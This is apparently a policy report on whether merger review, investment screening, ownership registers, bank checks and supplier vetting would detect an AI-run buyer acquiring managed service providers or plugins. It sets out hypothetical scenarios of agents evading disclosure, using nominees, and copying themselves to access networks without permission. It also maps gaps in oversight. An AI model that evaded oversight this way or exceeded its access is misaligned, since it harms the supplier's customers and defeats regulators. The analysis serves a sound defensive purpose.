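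Some questions in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) come closer to security, such as whether companies should have to report what they sell to the Department of War and whether they have met their foreign-investment obligations. The request also seeks comment on requiring companies to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing, but it contains no question about whether an AI agent chose the target or would run it after the purchase.

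### Merger review in Europe

Companies must file a merger with the European Commission if their annual sales are high enough, whatever the price. Under the main test, their combined worldwide sales must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have sales of more than €250 million in the European Union (EU). An alternative test lowers these thresholds to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds conditions on sales in at least three EU countries. Neither test is met if every company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same country. A newly formed buyer with no sales of its own would therefore not normally have to file with the Commission.

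Some national authorities can *call in* a smaller deal, which means demanding a review that the rules don't otherwise require. Ireland's competition authority can do this for a deal of any size that may affect competition in Ireland. In 2024 Italy used a similar power to call in the chip company Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software firm. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it that December. These powers concern competition, as they do in the United States.

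### CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews purchases for risks to national security. Its reviews have no minimum deal price. It can review any deal that could give a *foreign person* control of an American business, and some smaller investments in companies that hold sensitive personal data or work with critical technology or infrastructure. A foreign person can be a foreign citizen, government or company, or an American company that one of them controls.

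CFIUS defines control broadly as the power to decide important matters by almost any means, even if no one uses that power. In an example from the US federal regulations, an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreigners share the other half. The foreigners have control because they financed their investment jointly and vote together, although none of them owns more than a tenth of the company.

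Most filings are voluntary. Buyers must file before closing mainly when the target has technology that the seller would need a licence to export to them, or when a foreign government owns a large part of the buyer and the target is in a sensitive field. CFIUS can open a review itself, even after a deal has closed, and the President can order the buyer to sell the target.

In March 2020 President Trump ordered a Chinese company, Beijing Shiji, to sell StayNTouch, an American supplier of hotel management software that Shiji had bought in 2018. The order also barred Shiji from accessing hotel guests' data through StayNTouch until the sale. The danger came from the supplier's access to its customers' information, much as it would if someone bought the hospital's MSP.

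A purchase worth about $2.9 million led to a similar order in January 2026. The buyer, HieFo, had to give up chip-making assets it had bought from the American firm Emcore in April 2024. According to the order, a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo, so it counted as foreign for this purpose even though it was registered in Delaware.

By then, both buyers had owned their acquisitions for well over a year. Most of the private buyers who turned plugins and browser extensions against their users did so within four months of buying them.

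### The British Act

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British buyers as well as foreign ones and sets no minimum purchase price. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in Britain, and again before passing 50% or reaching 75%. Paul Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) adds that gaining the power to pass or block shareholders' resolutions also requires notification.

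The Act lists 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including defence, communications and AI. One of them, data infrastructure, includes some businesses with administrative access to systems that public authorities rely on, so an MSP could fall under the Act because of its access. In March 2026 the government announced plans to revise the list, for example by adding water. Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms* explains that the old list stays in force until new legislation replaces it.

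Outside the listed areas, ministers can call in a purchase for review if they reasonably suspect a security risk. They normally must do so within six months of learning of the purchase, and no later than five years after it happened. The power also covers assets such as source code, so it could apply when a buyer acquires a plugin but not the company that owns it.

If a buyer completes a purchase without a required approval, the purchase is legally void. But someone who has already received an MSP's passwords could keep using them until the MSP or its customers changed them.

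### Screening in the European Union

Most of the EU's new rules on foreign investment do not apply yet. The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, and countries have until 17 January 2028 to adapt, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then the 2019 regulation remains in place, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* notes. The 2019 regulation helps governments share information about foreign purchases but does not oblige them to screen any.

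From 2028 every EU member state will have to screen investments in a common set of fields, including AI and digital infrastructure. Each government will still make its own decisions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The rules will also cover a buyer based in the EU if someone outside the EU ultimately controls it (Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening*). Governments will need the power to call in unreported deals for at least 15 months after closing, and in some cases for up to five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026).

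Many countries already have their own laws for screening foreign investment. Since January 2025, Ireland has required filings for some purchases of €2 million or more by buyers from outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. A filing can be required because the deal involves access to sensitive information, including personal data. Ministers can also review smaller purchases.

### A buyer run by an AI agent

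None of these laws has a category for AI agents, and no authority appears to have ruled on a buyer run by one. Officials would probably treat the agent as a tool and look for the people or companies behind it.

The HSR rules for US merger review, published by GPO (2010), the US government's printing office, count a person who buys through "agents" as the buyer. The provision was written with human agents in mind, but the result should be the same for software. If an American gives an AI agent complete freedom to run an LLC but keeps the right to the LLC's profits, the American is still the ultimate parent. So would be a human who is the single member of an Artificial Intelligence Company under Delaware's draft bill. An LLC with no members would probably be its own ultimate parent.

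A human would have to certify the filing. For a corporation, this can be any officer or director. If the buyer has no officers, directors or partners, an "individual exercising similar functions" must do it, according to GPO (2011). It is unclear who that would be in an LLC that an agent runs alone. An owner could solve this by appointing an officer. The officer need not hold a senior post in the parent company, since Berg (2024), a member of the FTC's staff, confirmed that an authorised officer of a company the parent controls may sign. The officer vouches for the filing's accuracy and risks prosecution for lying, but need not have chosen the deal or understand the agent's reasons for it.

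CFIUS would mainly ask whether a foreign person controls the buyer. The agent has no nationality. If an American owns the buyer and runs the agent on the firm's own computers, using a model downloaded from a Chinese developer, the developer probably has no control, because it can no longer direct what the model does. If the developer ran the model on its own servers and could change the agent's instructions, CFIUS could argue that the developer had the power to decide important matters for the buyer. If a foreign government told the agent what to buy and an American only signed the papers, CFIUS would have a strong claim to jurisdiction, but it could act only if someone discovered the arrangement.

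An agent that no one controls would fall outside CFIUS's powers if it acted through an American company with no foreign owners. The British Act would still apply if the target had a sufficient link to Britain, because ministers can intervene without showing that the buyer or the agent is foreign. They would need to identify the legal owner to enforce an order.

### Four purchases compared

Suppose a Brazilian investor with no other businesses sets up a Delaware company and has an AI agent run it. The company then buys all the shares of an American supplier with staff and customers in Britain and Ireland. In the table, "filing" means the buyer must notify officials before the purchase, "could intervene" means officials may open a review on their own initiative, and "nothing" means the regime does not apply.

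| | Plugin business, six figures | Software firm, $1 million | MSP, $50 million | Security company, $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Could intervene | Could intervene | Could intervene | Filing, if both sides are large enough |
| European Commission merger review | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Irish merger review | Could intervene | Could intervene | Could intervene | Could intervene |
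| CFIUS, Brazilian owner | Could intervene | Could intervene | Could intervene | Filing, if its technology needs an export licence; otherwise could intervene |
| CFIUS, American owner | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK Act | Could intervene | Could intervene | Filing, if it does listed work for public bodies; otherwise could intervene | Filing, if it works in a listed area; otherwise could intervene |
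| Irish foreign-investment screening | Could intervene | Could intervene | Filing, if it has access to sensitive data | Filing, if it has access to sensitive data |

The conditions in the last two columns are based on what such companies usually do. Buying a $1 million firm in one of Britain's listed sectors would also require British approval.

Regulators could intervene, but that is less protection than it seems. Merger review would help only if the purchase also threatened competition, which is unlikely when the buyer has no other businesses. For security reviews, officials have to hear about the sale, and the smallest sales attract the least attention. In 2023 CFIUS opened formal inquiries into 60 unreported deals and requested filings for 13 of them. Officials may learn little even from a public listing, since the one for Essential Plugin did not name the company.

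The $50 million MSP is the most worrying case because it could have administrator passwords for hundreds of organisations, yet its price is well under half the American filing threshold. If it operated only in the United States and the investor were American, neither merger review nor CFIUS would examine who was getting those passwords.

### The case for reviewing more suppliers

Lowering the price at which buyers must file would do little unless governments also changed the legal test. If the HSR threshold fell to $40 million, the FTC would learn of the MSP's sale but would still have no power to block it for security reasons.

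A more direct reform would require a security review whenever a supplier with wide privileged access is sold, whatever the price or the buyer's nationality. The trigger could be the number of organisations whose systems the supplier can administer, or whether they include a hospital or power company. The British and Irish laws already take some account of what a company can access. Price is a poor guide to that access, as the sale of Display Widgets showed.

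Such a review would make the buyer name an owner and wait, and it would leave a record for investigators. It could also cover the dental software firm's purchase, in which nobody intended any harm. An official could approve that deal on condition that the AI agent had no access to patients' files.

In the United States, Congress would probably have to create the new test. The FTC can require information in an HSR filing only if it is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal breaks competition law. The Texas court struck down the expanded form partly because the FTC had not shown that it met this standard, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). Questions about customers' passwords would be even harder to defend under that standard.

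### Volume, delay and cost

The American agencies received reports of 2,555 deals in the year to September 2026, according to preliminary figures in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). Requiring reports for purchases of small suppliers could add many more. If 1% of the 60,000 plugins in the WordPress directory changed hands in a year, those sales alone would add 600 filings, nearly a quarter of the current American total.

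Most of those filings would be harmless, which makes it hard to review them well. Suppose 3 of the 600 buyers are hostile, and reviewers flag 2 of them along with 5% of the honest buyers. They would flag about 32 buyers, 30 of them honest. Investigating 32 buyers is feasible, but sellers dealing with the 30 honest ones might lose their sales.

Delay matters more in small sales than in large ones. Essential Plugin's sale took only six weeks. According to Paul Weiss, British officials clear about 95% of notifications within 30 working days, which is also six weeks. A review of that length, starting once the parties had agreed terms, could nearly double the time the sale took. Some owners might instead abandon the software, leaving users with an unmaintained plugin, or give it to a volunteer, as event-stream's creator did.

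The American merger-review system would be far too expensive to copy for purchases of small suppliers. Its lowest filing fee is $35,000, more than twice the price of Display Widgets. Companies spent about $139.3 million completing the expanded form for 3,514 filings, or almost $40,000 each, according to FTC figures in Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*. A second request costs an average of $4.3 million and adds 7.9 months. A cheaper review is possible, since Britain charges no fee for a notification and CFIUS charges none for its short form. Sellers might still need a lawyer to tell them whether the rules apply.

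A hostile buyer might also ignore the requirement. Fines would do little to deter a criminal using a false name, and even less to deter an AI agent with no principal. The rule would work better if it also bound the seller and if marketplaces refused to complete a sale without proof of approval. Much of the burden would then fall on honest sellers, but sellers are the easiest party for a government to reach because they usually use their real names and have something to lose.

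These costs are easier to justify for MSPs than for plugins. Selling an MSP already involves lawyers and weeks of paperwork, and one bad buyer could gain access to hundreds of companies' email and backups. For plugins, WordPress.org holds new releases for six hours and examines the code, which a review of the buyer would not do. The hold costs the seller nothing.

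## Would ownership disclosure and identity checks reveal an AI agent behind the buyer?

Ownership disclosure can reveal the people behind a buyer, but it would probably not reveal that an AI agent makes the buyer's decisions. Disclosure forms cover only human beings, so a company can complete them truthfully without mentioning the agent. Nearly all companies in the United States are now exempt from filing these forms. Banks still ask who owns a company before opening an account, but they request much the same information. Several proposals would identify the agent itself, though they would work best for agents whose owners have no reason to hide them.

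### How the rules lead to a human being

The international standard on company ownership is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Since a revision in 2022, the recommendation has required countries to give their authorities access to "adequate, accurate and up-to-date information" on companies' true owners, as FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains. A country can keep a register or use another method that works as quickly. FATF found that countries did better when they combined several sources, such as a register and the companies' own records.

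The search for a beneficial owner has up to three steps:

1. **Ownership.** The company names anyone who ultimately holds more than a certain share of it. Each country sets the threshold, which FATF caps at 25%.
2. **Control by other means.** If nobody holds that much, or the shareholders may not be the ones in charge, the company names anyone who controls it in another way, for example through a contractual right to appoint the directors.
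3. **Senior manager.** If the company still has nobody to name, it gives the person who holds its top management job. This person may own nothing.

Suppose a company called Buyer buys the managed service provider (MSP) that runs a hospital's servers. The MSP's founder takes a 30% stake in Buyer, and a company called Holding has the other 70%. Ana owns 60% of Holding and Ben owns 40%. They have told Carla, the only director of both companies, to do whatever an AI agent recommends. The agent chose the MSP, negotiated the price by email and now decides what the MSP's technicians do each day.

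Multiplying the shares along the chain gives each person's indirect stake in the MSP:

Ana: 60% × 70% = 42%

Ben: 40% × 70% = 28%

Founder: 30%

All three are above 25%, so Buyer names them all. The form is accurate, but it does not name the agent. No ownership calculation could identify the agent, because it owns nothing.

Suppose that Holding owns all of Buyer, and that ten investors each own 10% of Holding. Nobody reaches 25%, so Buyer has to consider whether anyone controls it by other means. If one investor can rewrite the agent's instructions, that investor probably controls Buyer and should be named on the form. If all ten would have to agree to any change, there may be no controller to name, in which case Buyer names Carla as senior manager. An official who reads the form cannot tell Buyer from an ordinary company with ten small investors and a human boss.

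The control test is broad enough to cover the agent's role, but it applies only to persons, so the agent does not have to register. British government guidance on "significant influence or control" includes someone outside the board who regularly directs or influences much of it. A human consultant whose advice Carla always followed might therefore have to register.

Governments could also ask whether software can buy companies or sign contracts for the business without a person approving each deal. At present, an owner can hide an agent without lying. A dishonest owner could still lie when asked, but prosecutors could then charge the owner with making a false statement. A general question about using AI would be less useful because so many companies would answer yes.

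### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required about 32 million companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or had "substantial control". Reporting began in 2024, but on 26 March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States.

The exemption became permanent in August 2026. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement burdensome and said the change would not compromise national security. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz write in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that about 20,000 companies still have to report. Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key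 NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) cites a FinCEN estimate of 11,667. Both figures are less than 0.1% of the number of companies originally required to report.

Whether a company has to report depends on where it was formed, not who owns it, although Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, describes the companies that still have to report as foreign-owned. A Delaware company owned by a Brazilian investor does not have to report, but a company formed in Brazil must report if it registers to do business in an American state. It can leave out any owners who are "US persons".

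FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about American companies and individuals. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law and that the deletion would deprive investigators of evidence. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

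Other states want the courts to strike down the Act itself. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to it, arguing that only the states have the power to regulate corporations (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)).

New York has its own ownership disclosure law for limited liability companies (LLCs), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the federal Act's definitions, so the federal exemption narrowed it too. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have separated the two laws. As the law firm Troutman explains, only LLCs formed abroad and authorised to do business in New York have to report. Those authorised before 2026 must file by 31 December. The state can fine late filers up to $500 a day. It does not publish the owners' names.

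### Britain and the European Union

Since 2016, most British companies have had to declare the people who control them, including anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. These names go on a register that anyone can read online for free. But for years Companies House, the agency that runs the register, accepted names without checking them. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company in the name of Vince Cable, then the business secretary, to show how easy it was. He did the same with other politicians' names in 2016. In 2018 a court convicted him of filing false information.

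Britain began requiring identity checks on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove who they are before taking office, and existing directors and controlling owners have had about a year from that date to do the same. They can do this online by matching their face to a photo document, at a post office, or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. These checks should prevent a repeat of Brewer's trick, but they would not affect Ana, Ben or Carla, who are using their own names.

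If all the companies in the example were British, someone looking into the MSP would also need to read several entries. The MSP's entry would list Buyer, Buyer's entry would list Holding and the founder, and Holding's entry would list Ana and Ben.

A new European Union (EU) anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more and lets the European Commission lower it for riskier kinds of company. Companies must look for control by other means even when they have found an owner through shareholdings. A company that finds nobody must say so, explain why and list its senior managers. In the example with ten investors, Buyer would have to explain why it had named only Carla, which would give an official a reason to ask how the company makes decisions.

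This table shows what would happen to Buyer in four places:

| Where Buyer is formed | Does it report its owners to a register? | Who can see the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | No | Nobody, as there is no entry |
| Brazil, if it also registers in a US state | Yes, except owners who are US persons | Mainly government agencies |
| Britain | Yes | Anyone |
| An EU country, from July 2027 | Yes | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |

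### Banks, payment firms and formation agents

Someone buying a supplier usually needs a bank account, and American banks still have to ask about owners even though the government no longer does. When a company opens an account, the bank collects the names of everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and of one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can normally take the customer's word about who owns the company unless it has a reason for doubt. Bisanz and colleagues note that the August rule did not remove banks' duty to ask about owners, but that FinCEN is legally required to revise that duty to fit the narrower reporting law.

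Buyer's bank would therefore learn about Ana, Ben, the founder and Carla. It would check their names against sanctions lists, ask what the company does, and monitor the account for payments that do not match the answer. If Buyer had told the bank that it invests in IT companies, paying for an MSP would look normal. The bank might notice that software was operating the account, but many businesses automate their payments.

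American payment companies must have controls against money laundering, but the rule on identifying a company's owners does not apply directly to all of them. Britain and the EU require *formation agents*, which file the paperwork that creates a company, to identify their customers' owners, but American federal law generally does not.

### Do the checks work?

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 formation agents in about 180 countries. They randomly varied details such as where the customer came from and whether the message mentioned the international rules, to see what changed the agents' behaviour.

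The rules called for proof of identity, such as a certified copy of a passport. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity document at all. Many firms never replied, which could reflect caution or a lack of interest.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less careful. One careful firm does little good if the customer can go to a less careful one. If each firm that replied had an independent 22% chance of asking for no documents, a customer with ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that asked for none.

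The experiment is more than ten years old. Many countries have since introduced ownership registers or tightened their checks, so a new test might give better results. Nobody appears to have tested whether firms treat a customer differently when an AI agent writes the emails. The agent would probably do no worse than the researchers' invented consultants, who also dealt with firms only by email.

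AI models struggled with identity checks in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, but AI can make forged documents cheaper. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a $15 picture of a fake British passport from a website that claimed to use AI. One success does not show how often such forgeries work, and an in-person check or a request to scan the passport's chip would probably have exposed this one.

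### People who lend their names

Better identity checks do not help when a real person with real documents agrees to stand in for someone else. The Americans who helped North Korean IT workers did this, often for a small share of the income. In company law, such a person is called a *nominee*, and FATF's revised standard requires nominees to disclose whom they act for. The standard also forbids companies from issuing new shares of the bearer type, which helped to hide who owned Crypto AG.

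These rules do not fit a nominee who acts for an AI agent. According to Troutman, New York's law does not count a nominee as a beneficial owner if they act "on behalf of another individual". Suppose Dora holds all the shares in a company for an agent that has no principal. The agent is not an individual, so on a literal reading the exception does not apply and the company must name Dora as its owner. It would also have to name her if she had bought the company with her own money and ran it herself, so naming her does not reveal the agent.

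This may still be useful. Investigators could find Dora, ask who contacted her and trace the money she received. If a person was directing the agent, Dora's messages might lead to that person. If nobody was, the authorities could at least order Dora, as the legal owner, to shut the company down. But she might not know how to stop the agent, and the authorities would do none of this until something made them suspicious.

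### Identifying the agent itself

Another approach is to make agents carry their own identification. *How to Count AIs* illustrates why this is hard with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

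The article distinguishes *thin* identity from *thick* identity. Thin identity means connecting each action to a human principal, much as a bank connects a payment to a customer. The hospital would then know whom to sue and who might be able to stop the agent. Thick identity means telling agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm and not on an unrelated copy. This matters more when the principal could not reasonably have known what the agent was doing.

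In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about the system, such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused problems before. The founder of a managed service provider could then look up the agent that had offered to buy the business.

Payment companies have built narrower versions, sometimes under the name "know your agent". In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its messages to an online shop with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature to confirm that Visa recognises the agent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, the user signs a record of what the agent may buy. In a dispute, that record can help show whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

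Both systems were designed for shopping. Someone buying a company usually pays by bank transfer, often through a lawyer, and the seller sees only emails and contracts, which carry no such signature. A similar system would reveal an agent behind an acquisition only if banks, lawyers or business marketplaces adopted it.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how existing login standards could apply to AI agents inside organisations, so that an organisation can tell which agent did something and who authorised it. Such records could help an MSP's staff notice that an agent was issuing the new owner's orders. They would help outsiders less, because the owner would control them.

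### Companies as identity cards

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AIs would run. The owners would have to identify themselves publicly, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record. Delaware's draft bill has a similar aim, since each of its AI-run companies would have a single named member.

An owner would give the A-corp's AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Any action under the certificate would count as the company's own, so the company could not avoid responsibility by blaming an agent. Without the certificate, an agent could not make a contract for the company or spend its money. This would solve the thin problem, because every official action would lead back to a named owner.

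The solution to the thick problem relies on incentives. AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any other agent might waste or steal the company's resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money and close. Each surviving A-corp would behave more or less like a single agent with stable goals, and the threat of losing money in a lawsuit could deter it from causing harm.

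This argument is persuasive when an agent wants to stay in business, but weaker when it bought an MSP to get a single hospital's records. Once it had copied them, it might not care if a court took everything the company owned. The certificate also controls only what the law recognises, so an agent without one could not sign a contract for the A-corp but could still run commands on the hospital's server if it had the MSP's password.

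The A-corp would have to show its certificate to the MSP's founder, who could then refuse to sell. As under Delaware's draft, the hospital might never see the certificate. According to the article, voluntary adoption probably will not be enough, and governments may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce against someone running an agent in secret.

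Some agents may have no traceable owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes assigning them one. If the software is on a server that only one person or company uses, that party would own it. If it runs in a large cloud service, it would generally belong to whoever first gained access to the decrypted software and took control of it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for agents that would otherwise not be worth capturing.

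Fagan is mainly concerned with ownerless software that avoids tax, and giving such software an owner is a sensible way to address that. Doing the same to an agent that ran an MSP would be riskier, because whoever captured the agent might also get the passwords it held, and a criminal could capture it first. A bounty open only to approved investigators would reduce this risk.

### Privacy and cost

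A missing agent identifier doesn't prove that a buyer is human, because an agent that writes from its owner's email account looks like its owner. To rule agents out, a seller would need every buyer to prove that they were human, which is hard to do without intruding on their privacy. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove this without revealing who they are. But a person could lend a credential to an agent, just as people already lend their names to companies. An agent identifier that follows an agent everywhere could also create a record of what its user buys and reads.

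Ownership registers raise similar concerns. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that letting the general public see companies' beneficial owners seriously and unjustifiably interfered with the owners' privacy. Journalists and campaigners can still apply for access if they have a legitimate interest. Restricting public access protects owners from stalkers and fraudsters, but it makes it harder for a hospital to look up the new owner of its MSP. A register could reduce this conflict by publishing changes of control and any use of an AI agent to run the company, while keeping the owner's personal details private.

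The Treasury's main complaint about the American law was its cost. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Across 32 million companies, that comes to at least $2.7 billion, and most of those companies have no access to anyone else's systems. Requiring disclosure only from suppliers with wide privileged access, and from anyone who buys such a supplier, would cost far less. A question about AI agents would also be more useful, because officials would have few enough answers to read them.

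## Would a customer's vetting of its suppliers notice?

A customer that vets its suppliers might learn that one has a new owner, though often months after the sale. It would rarely learn that an AI agent does the supplier's work. Most checks concern how well a supplier keeps outsiders away from its customers' data, and a supplier with a hostile owner can pass them because the owner is not an outsider.

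### From the first questionnaire to renewal

A hospital choosing a managed service provider (MSP) usually starts by deciding how closely to examine it. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy teaching software, quotes a buyer whose first step is "to determine the risk profile of a tool". An MSP that will hold administrator passwords should get the closest examination. If someone later buys the MSP, its risk rating stays the same unless the hospital thinks to reassess it.

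The supplier then fills in a questionnaire. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), which draws on interviews at Danish companies, lists IT and access policies, background checks, security documents and confidentiality among the typical subjects. A managed service provider that had replaced its technicians with an AI agent could truthfully answer that it checks the background of every employee, because the agent is not an employee.

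Some questionnaires do ask about owners. The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which many American universities use, asks suppliers about their ownership structure, including parent companies. Recent versions also ask about AI, but mainly about AI features in the product, not who does the supplier's work. An honest supplier would name its new parent company, but several of the university buyers doubted that they learned much from such forms, and one complained that suppliers sometimes answer "in very ambiguous ways".

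Large customers often want independent evidence as well. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor has checked how a company manages security. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A certified company must report a change of ownership to the body that certified it, but that body does not have to tell the company's customers. A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives more detail, because the auditor tests whether security measures worked over a period of several months. If an MSP changed hands in February, the report a hospital receives in March could cover only the months before the sale.

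An auditor is more likely than the hospital to notice an AI agent, because auditors commonly sample administrator accounts and ask who is responsible for each one. An account that belongs to software should lead to more questions, but if the agent works through a technician's account, the list will look normal.

Checking references helps expose a front company that has no real clients, but it is little help with a supplier that someone has bought, because the supplier's real clients can honestly praise the previous owner's work. References would not expose a competent AI agent either. Maintainers who had accepted code from "Kai Gritun" could have recommended the agent without knowing it was an AI.

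After the contract begins, much depends on how often the customer looks again. Suppose it reviews each supplier every *T* months, and a new owner waits *t* months before misusing the access. If the sale is equally likely to fall at any point between reviews, and *t* is less than *T*, then

chance of a review before the misuse = t / T

If a buyer waits four months before acting, which is longer than most buyers in the known cases waited, a yearly review has a one in three chance of happening in time. A customer that checks only when a three-year contract comes up for renewal has a one in nine chance. The real chances of noticing are lower, because the reviewer also has to ask about ownership and get an honest answer.

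The customer's accounts department may find out first. If the buyer acquired the MSP's contracts and not its shares, the invoices will show a new company name and bank account. A careful clerk would phone to rule out invoice fraud and learn that the change was genuine. Telling IT would then take almost no effort, but the clerk might approve the payment without doing so.

### Change-of-control clauses

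A *change-of-control clause* in a contract typically requires the supplier to tell the customer if the supplier is sold, and may let the customer refuse consent or end the contract. Without one, the customer may have no right to object to a sale of the supplier's shares.

Many contracts ban only *assignment*, the transfer of the contract to another company. Such a ban may not cover a purchase of the whole supplier. In 2007 the drug company Roche bought BioVeris, a diagnostics firm, by merging a new subsidiary into it. Another company, Meso Scale Diagnostics, argued that this broke a ban on assigning one of BioVeris's agreements. A Delaware court disagreed in 2013 because BioVeris had survived the merger and still held its own contracts. Courts elsewhere have sometimes ruled differently.

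If the clause allows notice after the sale, the hostile buyer will already be running the company that has to send it. Notice before the sale comes from the old owner, who is more likely to be honest and can still call off the deal. Sellers resist advance notice because customers may leave and staff may start looking for other jobs. A compromise is to notify only the customers that have given the supplier administrator access, and to bind them to secrecy until the sale closes.

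The clause also needs to cover indirect changes of control. In the earlier example, Holding owned most of Buyer, which owned the MSP. If someone later bought Holding, Buyer would still own the MSP, so a clause that covered only changes in the MSP's immediate owner would not apply. An ordinary change-of-control clause would also not apply if the MSP's owners stayed the same but told its director to follow an AI agent's instructions. For that case, the hospital would need a separate term requiring the MSP to disclose any software that can use the hospital's passwords without a person approving each action.

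Small customers rarely get such terms. A dental practice usually accepts the MSP's standard contract, perhaps through its own AI agent. Even a hospital with the right to leave may need months to find another MSP, and the old one still runs its servers in the meantime. The clause is therefore most useful if it also lets the customer suspend the supplier's access while investigating the buyer.

### What the law requires

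Some industries have binding rules on suppliers. In the European Union (EU), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The NIS2 directive covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, as well as MSPs themselves. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law.

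The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, and the House of Commons held the main debate on its principles in January 2026. The bill would place medium-sized and large managed service providers under a regulator for the first time. Much of it depends on further regulations, so some of the new duties would begin later than the bill's passage through Parliament.

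| Rules | Ownership | Subcontractors | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The financial firm records the supplier's ultimate parent company | For important services, the supplier must announce material changes in advance, and the firm can object | The firm must limit access to what each task needs |
| NIS2 | No general duty to ask who owns a supplier | The duty covers direct suppliers | Organisations need access-control policies and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication |
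| UK bill, as introduced | No approval of an MSP's new owner | Regulators could designate critical suppliers | MSPs must manage risks to the systems they use to provide services |
| US defence, unclassified work | Limited, but expanding for larger contracts | The main security duties pass down to subcontractors that handle protected data | Contractors must restrict access to authorised users |
| US defence, classified work | The contractor must report changes of ownership and foreign interests | Subcontractors need their own clearance | People need clearance and a reason to see the information |

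Outside defence, DORA has the most demanding rules on supplier ownership. Financial firms send their registers of suppliers to regulators, and a firm must be able to end a contract if a supplier's situation changes in a way that could affect the service. But the register names a parent company rather than a person. The entry for the MSP in the earlier example would name Holding and give no sign that an AI agent ran the business.

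NIS2 and the British bill generally leave out small MSPs. The NIS2 threshold is roughly 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. An MSP with 80 customers and $1.7 million in revenue would normally be too small to be covered, although it might hold the passwords to 80 businesses. A hospital that NIS2 covers would still have to consider the risks from such a supplier. The British bill would let regulators designate a small supplier as critical if an attack on it could cause serious disruption.

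American rules for defence contractors mostly treat security and ownership separately. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began adding to contracts in November 2025, companies that handle sensitive unclassified information generally have to meet 110 security requirements. A merger may require a new assessment, but only if it significantly changes the network that the assessor examined. A new owner who changed only the orders given to staff would probably not trigger one.

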